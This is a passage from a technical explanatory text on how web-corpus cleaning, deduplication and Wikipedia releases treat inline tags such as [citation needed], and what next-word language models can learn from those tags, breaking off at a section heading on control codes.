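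Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose each processing step by experiment. They trained small models, of about 1.7 billion parameters, on data with and without the step, and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. In HellaSwag, for instance, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. None of the eight measures whether a model can tell that a claim is unsourced or disputed, so the scores would not have revealed any damage to that ability from a step that erased every tag.

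FineWeb does contain Wikipedia pages. Its datasheet suggests that developers add a separate copy of Wikipedia as well, because the formatting may be better.

### Extraction and filtering in FineWeb

C4's developers used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Penedo and colleagues went back to the HTML and ran Trafilatura, an open-source program that extracts a page's main text and leaves out menus and other surrounding material. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online report on the project, they used a setting that favours precision, which makes the program stricter about what it keeps. For the crawl that C4 was built on, the supplied text came to about 254 billion tokens after basic filtering and deduplication, and Trafilatura's came to about 200 billion. The model trained on the Trafilatura text did better.

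Trafilatura probably keeps most inline tags, because each appears on a rendered page as a few superscript words inside a paragraph of the main text. An extractor that skipped everything with the class name "noprint" would lose them. The warning banners at the top of some articles are in separate boxes, which look more like the boilerplate that Trafilatura is meant to remove.

The next filters discard adult sites, pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English, and pages that fail a set of rules from MassiveText, an earlier DeepMind corpus. Some of those rules discard repetitive pages, but they shouldn't affect ordinary tagged articles, because the words "citation needed" would have to fill a large part of a page to trigger them. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these filters.

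Penedo and colleagues then tested the C4 rules separately. The punctuation rule, which discards any line without an end mark, improved the HellaSwag score most but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together removed about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone, so the team adopted all of them and left out the punctuation rule. Because the adopted rules include the one against curly brackets, FineWeb, like C4, should contain few pages that explain how to type {{citation needed}}.

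The FineWeb paper's description of the C4 rules doesn't mention citation markers. The code that builds FineWeb is public in *DataTrove*, Hugging Face's text-processing library. If its C4 filter follows the original code, which deletes the markers before checking punctuation, [citation needed] is probably missing from FineWeb too. Anyone can check this by searching the public dataset for the string.

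The stronger tags survive filtering more often in FineWeb than in C4. The table shows the expected result for three possible endings of the kendo paragraph, assuming Trafilatura kept the tag.

| End of the paragraph | C4 | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1919.[citation needed] | Claim stays, tag goes | Claim stays, tag probably goes |
| 1919. [citation needed] | Whole paragraph goes | Claim stays, tag probably goes |
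| 1919.[dubious – discuss] | Whole paragraph goes | Claim and tag both stay |

FineWeb therefore keeps the disputed claims that C4 dropped by accident, along with the warning.

Penedo and colleagues also designed three filters. They looked for statistics that differed between a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, then tested 16 possible cut-offs. The three they chose discard a page if too few of its lines end in punctuation, too much of it consists of repeated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point.

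A page is removed if fewer than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. A few paragraphs that end in a tag don't change the result, but footnotes could, as in C4. If the program left markers such as [3] in place, a carefully referenced article might fall below 12% and be removed, while an article with no references passed.

### How MinHash treats a tagged copy

Deduplication determines whether a model trains on Wikipedia's tagged page or on an untagged copy from another site. FineWeb uses MinHash, a method that finds nearly identical pages.

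The program first breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that occur in either. Comparing every pair of pages this way would take far too long, so MinHash estimates the similarity from a short signature:

1. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words.
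2. The program keeps only the smallest number on the page.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each page a signature of 112 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into 14 groups of eight.
5. If two pages have the same eight numbers in any one group, it treats them as duplicates.

The method works because two pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*. Across both pages together, any of the distinct sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest number. If that sequence is one they share, their minimums agree, and otherwise they don't. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s^8, and the chance that at least one of the 14 groups agrees is:

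```
P(match) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^14
```

Penedo and colleagues aimed to catch pages at least 75% similar to each other. Under the formula, two pages that are 75% similar have a 77% chance of being matched, and two that are 85% similar have a 98.8% chance.

Suppose a page has 500 words, and another website has a copy with a two-word tag, such as [failed verification], after one sentence. The untagged page has 496 five-word sequences. The tag breaks the four that span the point where it is inserted and creates six new ones. The two versions share 492 sequences out of 502, so *s* is 0.98. The chance that MinHash fails to match them is about three in a trillion.

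Adding more tags lowers the similarity only slowly. These figures assume that the tags are spread out and that no sequence occurs twice on the page.

| Two-word tags added to the 500-word page | Similarity | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |
| 15 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.56 | 12% |

Few real articles have 15 tags in 500 words. A single tag breaks a larger share of the sequences on a short page, but even a 50-word page with one tag has about a 94% chance of a match.

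Once the program has found a group of duplicates, it keeps one at random, regardless of the tag, and removes the rest. If Wikipedia's own page has the tag and nine other sites have copies without it, the tagged version has a one in ten chance of staying. The group can also include pages that don't match each other directly, because the program joins any two that both match a third.

Corrections also have little effect on MinHash similarity. If an editor changes the year in the kendo sentence from 1919 to 1920, the two versions share 491 of 501 sequences, again a similarity of 0.98. The program can keep an old copy with the wrong year and discard the corrected article.

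A model trained on the final dataset gets the claim without its [citation needed] tag whether deduplication runs before or after the C4 rules. Penedo and colleagues put deduplication before the rules when they describe how they built the dataset, but their datasheet lists it after them. If the C4 filter runs first, it deletes the tag, so the tagged and untagged copies are already identical when MinHash compares them. If deduplication runs first, MinHash keeps one of the two copies, and the filter then deletes the tag if that copy has one.

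### Matching exact spans

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, made thorough deduplication standard. They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, even though its developers had already removed repeated text. Models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Lee and her colleagues used MinHash to find near-copies and a separate method to find any stretch of at least 50 tokens repeated word for word.

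A tag can keep a program that looks for exact matches from removing a repeated passage. Suppose two websites share a passage of 80 tokens, and one copy has a tag in the middle. The tag splits the passage into two stretches of 40 tokens, neither of which is long enough to count as a repeat. Both copies stay, so the corpus contains the claim once with the tag and once without. If neither copy had the tag, the program would have removed the repeat.

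If a long page has 250 matching words on each side of the tag, the program can find both halves and cut them out of the tagged copy, leaving the tag with no claim in front of it. A model learns nothing about the original claim from a stray "[failed verification]" between unrelated pieces of text.

Developers still use both kinds of matching. RefinedWeb, the corpus that FineWeb's developers took as their model, used MinHash and exact matching together. DataTrove also includes example programs for removing repeated sentences and repeated spans. Sentence matching depends on where the program splits the text. If it includes the tag in the kendo sentence, the tagged and untagged versions don't match. If it ends the sentence at the full stop, they match, and the tag is grouped with the text that follows.

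### Why FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately

Penedo and colleagues first assumed they should remove duplicates across all 96 crawls. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, discarding any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of 350 billion of those tokens scored barely better than one trained on data with no duplicates removed, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

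To find out why, they took a crawl from 2013 and compared the 10% that deduplication had kept with the 90% it had removed. A model trained on the removed pages did better than one trained on the kept pages. The kept pages, which nobody had copied and which were gone by the next crawl, contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

They then ran MinHash on each crawl by itself. This left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing the huge groups of hundreds of thousands of near-identical pages, and that removing groups of fewer than about a hundred does harm. Four milder ways of removing duplicates across crawls also made the results worse:

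| What they kept only once | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| Each line of at least ten words, dropping pages left with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| Each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

The last method would match "August 1, 1919" with "August 2, 1920" because it treats every number as zero when comparing text.

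Because of this decision, FineWeb can contain the same Wikipedia article dozens of times, as it stood on different dates. Some versions may come from before an editor added a tag, some from while it was there and some from after another editor removed it. Suppose the kendo article appeared in all 96 crawls and had a [dubious – discuss] tag during 24 of them, and suppose each crawl also caught one copy on another site without the tag. On average, 12 of the 96 versions in the corpus would have the warning. (Real crawls miss many pages, so the true numbers would be lower.)

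In the training data for a model trained on those versions, the tag would follow the claim about one time in eight. The text wouldn't show whether the other versions were older, newer or copied from elsewhere. FineWeb stores each page's crawl date and web address, but in fields separate from the text. Deduplication across all crawls would have come closer to keeping the latest judgement by Wikipedia's editors, because it started with the newest crawl, but the benchmarks Penedo and colleagues used didn't measure this.

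### Filters that score whole pages or single lines

The rules described so far check surface features such as punctuation, but many developers now also use a language model to judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb, but a model trained on the filtered data scored 37% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb.

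The instructions tell Llama 3 to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but don't mention sources or accuracy. An article with a false date can therefore score as high as one with the right date, and a [dubious – discuss] tag would affect the score only if it made the text look untidy. Even then, the score applies to the whole page, so the filter would keep or remove all its claims together.

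*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026) examines a related kind of filter, a classifier trained to recognise a small set of good documents and then used to select similar ones from the web. The filter improved results on some tasks, but it didn't consistently make a model better at predicting text from the source used as the example of quality. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia therefore wouldn't necessarily teach a model more about how Wikipedia's editors write, and their tags are a tiny part of that writing.

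Filtering individual lines comes closer to filtering individual claims. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label problems line by line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, letting it create its own labels. The researchers grouped these labels into nine broad categories and trained a classifier to apply them to 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag and reached the same performance sooner, with up to 25% less data.

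A classifier for low-quality lines might well flag a line that holds only a reference or a stray tag. This would affect few inline tags, because most are part of a line of prose, and in web text a line is usually a paragraph. The classifier would keep or remove the kendo paragraph as a whole, including the claim and any tag. The tag could lower a paragraph's score and so lead to the removal of a disputed claim, as happened in C4. The published results cover HellaSwag and training speed, which can't reveal such an effect.

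### Wikipedia releases made from rendered pages

Some developers who add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their web text remove Wikipedia's own site from the crawl so that the articles don't appear twice. Copies on other sites usually stay. The separate copy then strongly affects whether the tags appear in the training data at all.

For years, most releases were made from wikitext, and the cleaning software deleted the tags along with the other templates. In *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, Wikimedia Enterprise, the branch of the Wikimedia Foundation that supplies data to companies, criticizes this process in general. It points out that most developers use their own scripts to flatten a dump into plain text, and so lose tables, fact boxes and the references that connect a statement to its source.

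Newer releases often start from rendered pages. The largest, *FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025), uses HTML copies from August 2025 and covers 325 languages, with about 6.6 million pages in English and 61.6 million in total. Penedo chose HTML because templates make parts of an article hard to reconstruct from wikitext.

*FineWiki*'s extraction program drops navigation menus, category lists, reference sections and message boxes, including the banners that editors put on articles with few or no sources. The text of an article with no sources therefore looks like the text of any other article.

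The documented list of what the program removes does not include inline tags. The program tries to preserve paragraphs, and the tags are part of them, so some or all of the tags may still be in the text. Searching the English files for "[citation needed]" and "[dubious" would show whether they are.

*FineWiki* stores each article's original wikitext, where available, in a separate field. Even if the program removed the tags, a developer could find them there by searching for all their template names, then put them back into the cleaned text. This would be much less work than processing the full edit history, which Ando and colleagues did, but it would recover only the tags present in August 2025.

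*Dataset Card for Enwiki Dataset* describes an automatically updated collection of about seven million English articles. This release also expands templates before converting the articles to Markdown, a simple text format, so it could contain the tags too unless a later step removes them. One version splits the articles into pieces of about 700 words for systems that look up text when they answer a question. A tag would normally stay in the same piece as its claim, but a banner at the top of the article would appear only in the first piece.

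### Warnings and scores in separate fields

KaraKaraWitch (2023), in *Dataset Card for SuperWIKI Cleaned*, describes a small release that removes article-level warnings from the text of English articles but lists the removed templates in a field called "issues". Another field groups notices that mean the same thing, such as "Few sources" and "More citations needed". KaraKaraWitch suggests that users consider adding the flags back if they want to tell people about possible problems.

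The same dataset has a list of the templates found in each article, which KaraKaraWitch included for debugging. If an article uses {{citation needed}}, the template's name should be on that list. A developer could use the list to find articles with at least one tagged claim, but couldn't tell which claim was tagged. In the kendo article, it could be the date, the place or another sentence.

The Structured Contents dataset preserves more information about sources. Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) published a test version in April 2025, and an update in May 2026 added scores from machine learning models and references in a form that programs can read. The dataset now has about 7.6 million English and 2.9 million French articles, with text divided into sections and paragraphs. Developers could use the references to identify which statements have a source, information that is lost in plain text.

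Each article also comes with three scores for its latest version. "Revert risk" estimates how likely other editors are to undo the latest edit. "Reference need" concerns missing citations, and "reference risk" concerns the sources the article cites. The reference need score probably shares the limits of Baigutanova and colleagues' model, which the Foundation uses for the same purpose.

Unlike the tags, the scores cover every article, including the many with doubtful sentences that editors never tagged. But each score describes a whole article, so a page with 99 well-sourced sentences and one invented date could score very well, while a page of correct facts could score poorly because it has no footnotes. The scores also don't show that anyone disputes a claim, as [dubious] and [disputed] do, and the documentation lists no field for inline tags.

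| Release | Starts from | Article-level warnings | Inline tags | Other information about sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *FineWiki* (2025) | Rendered pages | Removed from the text | Possibly in the text; recoverable from the wikitext | Original wikitext, where available |
| SuperWIKI Cleaned (2023) | Rendered pages | Moved to a separate field | Not located; the template list may name them | List of all templates in the article |
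| Enwiki Dataset | Expanded templates | Possibly in the text | Possibly in the text | None documented |
| Structured Contents (May 2026) | Wikimedia's own parsed articles | No documented field | No documented field | References and scores for each article |

Training software normally reads only the text field, so the lists of issues, reference scores and stored wikitext can affect what a model learns only if a developer uses them to select articles or adds them to the text as labels.

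## What a next-word predictor can learn from a tag

A standard language model predicts each word only from the words before it, and a [citation needed] tag comes after the claim it marks. This order limits what the model can learn from the tag.

### The loss on a tagged claim

Training software scores each prediction with a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The loss on a passage is the sum over its words:

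```
L = sum of −log p(word | earlier words)
```

For a claim *c* followed by a tag *g*, the sum has two parts:

```
L(c, g) = L(c) + L(g | c)
```

The loss on a tagged claim has two parts, the loss on the claim's own words and the loss on the tag given the claim. The tag doesn't affect the first part, because every word of the claim comes before the tag.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "1919" a probability of 5% after "August 1," in the kendo sentence. Using natural logarithms, the loss on that word is 3.0, whether or not a tag follows. If the model gives the opening bracket a probability of 0.6%, and the rest of the tag 40% once the bracket is there, the tag adds about 6.0 to the total loss. The training step pushes the model towards "1919" exactly as hard as it would without the tag, and also makes the tag a little more probable after similar sentences. The model can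 therefore learn which claims tend to be tagged while still learning the claims as firmly as it would without the tags.

If the tag came first, the second part of the loss would be L(c | g), and the model could learn to predict the claim differently when a tag is present. Developers who add source labels to pretraining text usually put them at the front for this reason.

The two parts of the loss act on the same parameters, so training on the tag can change how a model represents the claim's words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this kind of influence by comparing ordinary models with models trained so that the loss on a later word could not alter the computation at earlier words. The restriction made little difference at the size of GPT-2 but mattered more for Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Today's large models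 may therefore compute more about whether a tag is likely to follow while processing a claim. But L(g | c) does not reward making "1919" less probable.

Labels at the end of a text can still improve a model's overall performance. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to predict a label after each document. With a detailed label for topic and format, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 47.3, and the model needed 80 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Appending the web address hardly helped. However, about 90% of the training sequences had these labels, and none of the labels described the status of a claim.

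### Exceptions to the rule

The tag can affect the loss on anything after it. If the next sentence of the kendo article names the organisation that adopted the term, the model predicts that name from context that includes the tag. The model could learn that text after a tag tends to be vaguer, or that more tags are likely to follow.

Some tags come before part of the claim they concern. In "many analysts[who?] believe that the economy will recover", the words about the economy follow the tag, so a model can learn to predict them differently when the tag is present. [Who?] can therefore change what a model learns more than [citation needed], which usually comes after the claim, although editors use [who?] only to ask who holds the view.

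The article might also restate the claim after the tag, for example by mentioning "the decades since 1919" two paragraphs later. Editors usually keep an article consistent, so the restatement will normally agree with the tagged sentence, and the model learns to repeat the date despite the tag. A discussion page where editors quote the sentence and then reject it would be more informative, but most prepared Wikipedia releases contain only articles.

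Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, so a tag may precede an unrelated page. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, where they trained models to link facts to document identifiers. In early tests, the model could use words from neighbouring documents in the same sequence, and it linked identifiers to facts from the wrong documents. They had to block access to neighbouring documents for the method to work.

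Models such as T5 are an exception of another kind. T5's training removes short stretches of text, and the model fills each gap using the words on both sides. If the gap covers "1919" and a [dubious – discuss] tag follows it, the loss is:

```
−log p("1919" | words before the gap, words after the gap, including the tag)
```

T5 could learn to fill in a masked date differently when a tag follows it. If the masked date is "1919", training still makes "1919" more probable when the tag is present. Whether it also makes that date more probable in untagged text depends on how the model generalises. In practice, T5 had little chance to learn from the most common tag because the C4 cleaning code had deleted it.

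### The base rate

Even a model that predicts tags perfectly well will hardly ever write one, because tags are so rare. In this invented example, 30% of sentences lack support, and editors tag 2% of those. They never tag a supported sentence. Out of 1,000 sentences:

| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks support | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| Has support | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

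The tag follows 0.6% of sentences. A model that matches the corpus but can't distinguish supported from unsupported sentences gives the tag a probability of 0.6% after every sentence. A model that identifies unsupported sentences without error should give it 2% after those and zero after the rest. If this second model always outputs the most probable continuation, it never writes the tag. If it samples continuations according to their probabilities, it leaves 98% of unsupported sentences untagged, as Wikipedia's editors do, because training rewards matching their behaviour.

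In this example, every tagged sentence lacks support, so a tag is strong evidence that a sentence is unsupported. The lack of a tag is almost no evidence that a sentence is supported, because 294 of the 994 untagged sentences (29.6%) are unsupported, compared with 30% of all sentences.

Distinguishing supported sentences from unsupported ones also reduces loss only slightly. With natural logarithms, the average loss from predicting whether a tag follows is about 0.037 per sentence for the model that can't distinguish them and 0.029 for the one that can, a difference of 0.007. If a sentence has 25 tokens with an average loss of 2 each, its total loss is 50, so perfectly identifying which claims lack support would reduce the loss by about one part in 7,000.

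Cleaning and copying make the tag even rarer. If only one in eight copies of a tagged sentence keeps its tag, the rate falls from 0.6% to 0.075%.

A model can learn to handle rare cases. In an artificial number task, Wu and colleagues found that a small model learned to prepare a calculation that was needed for only 1% of its predictions. On those predictions, its error was less than a tenth that of a model that couldn't prepare in advance. But the task had little else to learn, whereas a language model has to use the same parameters for everything on the web.

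A developer can measure the probability a model assigns to "[citation needed]" after any sentence and compare it with the probability after other sentences, without waiting for the model to write the tag. In the invented example, where the probabilities are 2% and zero, this comparison would be a perfect detector. On real text, it would have the same weakness as the citation classifiers, since a high probability wouldn't mean that the sentence was doubtful.

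### Writing a tag, judging a claim and hedging an answer

Three abilities are easy to confuse. A model can write the tag, for example by adding [citation needed] when it continues a Wikipedia article that says the term "kendo" was coined in 1919. It can judge whether a claim is sourced, as when a user asks if the article gives a source for that date and the model correctly says it doesn't. It can also hedge, as when a user asks when the term was coined and the model answers that it was reportedly in 1919.

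Pretraining on tagged text directly trains a model only to write tags. To judge a claim's status, the model has to connect a question in new words with a tag it saw after one particular sentence. Khalifa and colleagues ran into this problem with document identifiers. When they put the identifier once at the end of a document, the model learned to produce it after the full text but did not generalise to naming the source of an individual fact. They also tried putting the identifier after every sentence, which is closer to an inline tag. In another variant, the model answered the question, recited the rest of the document and then gave the identifier, so that the identifier followed the document's text as it had in training.

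Varied wording in the training data also affects how well a model can use what it learns. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that replies in German. They then asked the model to answer as Pangolin, without including the description in the prompt. When the training data repeated one description hundreds of times in the same words, the model succeeded in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With many paraphrases, the largest GPT-3 model reached 17%. Reciting the description was much easier, and even the smallest models learned to do it.

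An inline tag such as "citation needed" states the status of a claim in one fixed form, after one sentence. A model can easily memorise the one or two words of a tag on a claim about kendo, for example, but it may be unable to use them when someone asks about kendo in a chat.

A model that has learned that a claim is doubtful may still state it without hedging. Even an explicit warning in the prompt may not be enough. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even though the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 0%.

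Finetuning could in principle connect the three abilities. If a pretrained model already represents which claims attract tags, a modest number of examples might teach it to hedge on the kinds of claim that editors question, many of which are true.

### Learning which labels to rely on

A label could also change how firmly a model absorbs a claim, without giving the model any of these abilities. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found such an effect, which they call implicit meta-learning. The model learns from earlier training which kinds of text to absorb more strongly in later training.

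They took 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as nationality, occupation and date of birth. Every person got an alias, a random string that replaced the name. Short definitions linked aliases to people, and each definition began with a tag. The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them in pretraining. A definition might look like this, with the tag first, then the alias and the name:

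```
qwerty xyz Cleopatra
```

The experiment had two finetuning stages and a test:

1. The researchers finetuned Pythia 2.8B on 2,000 definitions, together with separate questions and answers about the same aliases. For half of the aliases, the definition had the "reliable" tag and the answers fitted the person named. If xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. For the other half, the definition had the "unreliable" tag and the answers were always wrong for the person named.
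2. They finetuned the model on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, and gave it no questions or answers about them. Only the tag could suggest which definitions to rely on.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fitted the definitions.

The model's answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant", and the result held over 20 runs with different random strings. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the tags was larger.

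The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition almost equally well, as measured by training loss, but it used one kind more than the other to answer questions. An unchanged loss on a claim's words therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on the claim to the same degree.

Several controls support the result. The gap disappeared when the first-stage tags no longer indicated which definitions were right, and it grew as the tags became more reliable. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the individual definition fitted the answers. The effect also appeared with questions about films and books, in other model families and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

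As a control, some of the new definitions began with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about the name, the model did better with these definitions than with those that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The safest reading is that the model relied less on definitions with the unreliable tag. It is less clear that it learned to rely especially on those with the reliable tag.

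In the main experiment the tag came before the text, unlike most Wikipedia tags. The researchers also tried other orders. The one closest to a claim followed by [dubious] put the alias first, then the name and then the tag. In that order, direct questions about the name showed no effect, while questions like those in the training data showed a weaker effect. The effect also appeared in T5, which can read on both sides of a gap, but with only one of two datasets. The tag came first in the T5 test too, so the result doesn't show what T5 would learn from a tag placed after the claim.

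The cause is uncertain. The model may have learned the tags as words for "is" and "isn't". Krasheninnikov, in a 2024 blog post with the same title, objects that this would explain how a model reads a tagged sentence, but not why training on the sentence changes the model by an amount that depends on the tag. The team also tried replacing the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. The model then absorbed the "is" statements better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about facts such as where the person lived.

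Another possibility is that the model stores the definitions with their tags and later retrieves only the reliable ones. The researchers tested this by training a simple classifier to detect, from the model's internal activations, which tag an alias's definition had carried. The classifier did no better than guessing when the tag had come first. The third possibility, which has some support, is that the first stage leaves the model in a state where training on a reliable-looking definition also improves its answers to related questions. Training on very large batches of examples should weaken this mechanism, and it did weaken the effect, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

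The classifier's failure suggests that a model can rely less on a claim because of a label, such as a tag, and still be unable to report that the claim was labeled.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar result with two invented news sources. Each source described the same chatbots differently, and the training data showed which source was usually right. For chatbots without such evidence, GPT-3 then had to recall a description:

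| How often the better source was right | Share of answers that matched it |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% (the sources were equally good) | 60% |

Here too, the source's name came before the description, and the model only had to recall the description. When the researchers asked it to act on the more reliable source, early results were inconclusive.

This would happen with Wikipedia's tags only if other training text showed that tagged claims are less dependable than untagged ones. That is plausible for [dubious], since reliable pages may contradict some of the claims it marks. It is less plausible for [citation needed], which often marks ordinary facts that other sites confirm. In the experiment, half of the first-stage definitions had the unreliable tag, and the model trained on them 20 times. Wikipedia's tags are rare and usually come after the claim,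 and most copies of a tagged claim lack them.

### When models start to separate true from false

The [dubious] tag would be more useful to a model that already separated true statements from false ones. Earlier studies had found that a simple linear classifier can often tell the two apart from a language model's internal activations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why next-word training would produce this separation when nobody labels the text true or false.

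One hypothesis is that false statements tend to occur together. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim on it is more likely to be false, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the next claim.

To check this, they used 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance. This is weaker support than it sounds, because "false" in the labelling scheme means that the text presents an event as not having happened. An article that correctly denied two rumours would therefore count as a cluster of falsehoods.

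The researchers then built a small artificial language in which each text paired two subjects with two attributes, as in "the capital of France, Paris". Both pairs were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both attributes were random. With a large number of possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair whether the text is true saves this much loss on the second, in bits:

```
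H(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2(1 − ρ)
```

The reduction in prediction loss is one bit when half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a single-layer model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches and began to separate true texts from false ones after about 7,500. The separation also appeared at 99.9%. A small reduction in loss can therefore be enough for a model to learn the distinction, at least when the text contains little else to learn.

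Large models behave in a broadly similar way. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Pythia 6.9B memorised facts and developed a separation between true and false text over the same period of training, but the separation developed more slowly. By training step 5,000, the model could complete 44% of a set of facts, and a classifier detecting whether the preceding text was true scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83.

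If doubtful claims cluster within articles, a model could lower its loss by treating a [dubious] tag as a sign that the next claims may be wrong too. The tag would then affect the claims after it more than the one it was attached to. The order of learning is another obstacle, since a model may memorise a false date well before it has any general way of representing that the date is false.

In these experiments, "true" meant the most common version in the training data. A correct claim without a source counts as true, so the separation between true and false does not help a model recognise the missing source that [citation needed] marks.

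### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model trained on contradictory text can learn to favour the correct version even without labels, but only for some kinds of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs the errors were random, and in others they followed one consistent false rule.

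The main measure is the share of probability that goes to the correct solution:

```
share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))
```

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The 474-million-parameter models had a different design and faced new problems, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Errors in the training data | 86 million parameters | 474 million parameters |
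| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Chosen by a pattern the model could learn | Not tested | 43.4% |

The models gave correct solutions modestly more probability than random errors, but no more than solutions that followed a consistent false rule. In the last row, the correct solution still had more probability than the wrong one used in training, 65% to 35%, but other wrong solutions took up much of the rest.

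A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87.4% for random errors at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov shows that this test exaggerates the preference, because a model that can't predict which error will appear spreads its probability over many errors, making each one less probable than the correct solution. He withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper for this reason. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the main result and left the correct solution with 55.6%.

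Results on Wikipedia text matched those for consistent errors. Krestnikov replaced names throughout a set of paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

None of these corpora had labels, so they show what a model does with conflicting claims when tags are missing. The kendo date is a harder case than a sum because a model can learn arithmetic and find that a wrong solution doesn't fit, but it can't work out from the rest of the sentence what year someone coined a word. The date it learns probably depends mostly on how many copies give each one. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, models preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. If 1919 is wrong and dozens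 of sites have copied it from Wikipedia, a tag that survives in one copy may be the only sign of doubt in the training data.

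## Labels placed before the text: metadata conditioning, 2019 to 2025

Unlike a tag that follows a claim, a label placed before it can change the loss on the claim's own words. Most research on such labels concerns whole documents. In metadata conditioning, developers put facts about a document, such as its web address, before its text during pretraining.

### How a label in front changes each prediction

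A label at the start of a document is part of the context for every later word. If a label *g* comes before a claim *c*, the loss is L(g) + L(c | g). Many developers train only on the second term, since the model doesn't need to predict the label.

The label saves the model some guesswork. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to work out the source *f* from the words so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

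```
p(next word | text so far) = sum over f of
    p(next word | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)
```

With a label, the model no longer has to guess the source, and only the prediction for that source remains.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of "1919" after "August 1," is 14% on fan sites about martial arts and 2% in reference works. If the opening words make the text 25% likely to be from a fan site and 75% likely to be from a reference work, the model gives "1919" a probability of 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 2%, or 5%. A label naming a fan site raises this to 14%, and the loss on "1919" falls from 3.0 to 2.0. A label naming a reference work lowers the probability to 2%, and the loss rises to 3.9.

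As with T5's masked dates, a label doesn't teach the model that the date is wrong. If a developer put the word "disputed" before the kendo sentence, training would still make the model more likely to produce "1919", though mainly after that label.

### Control codes and markers for good and bad text

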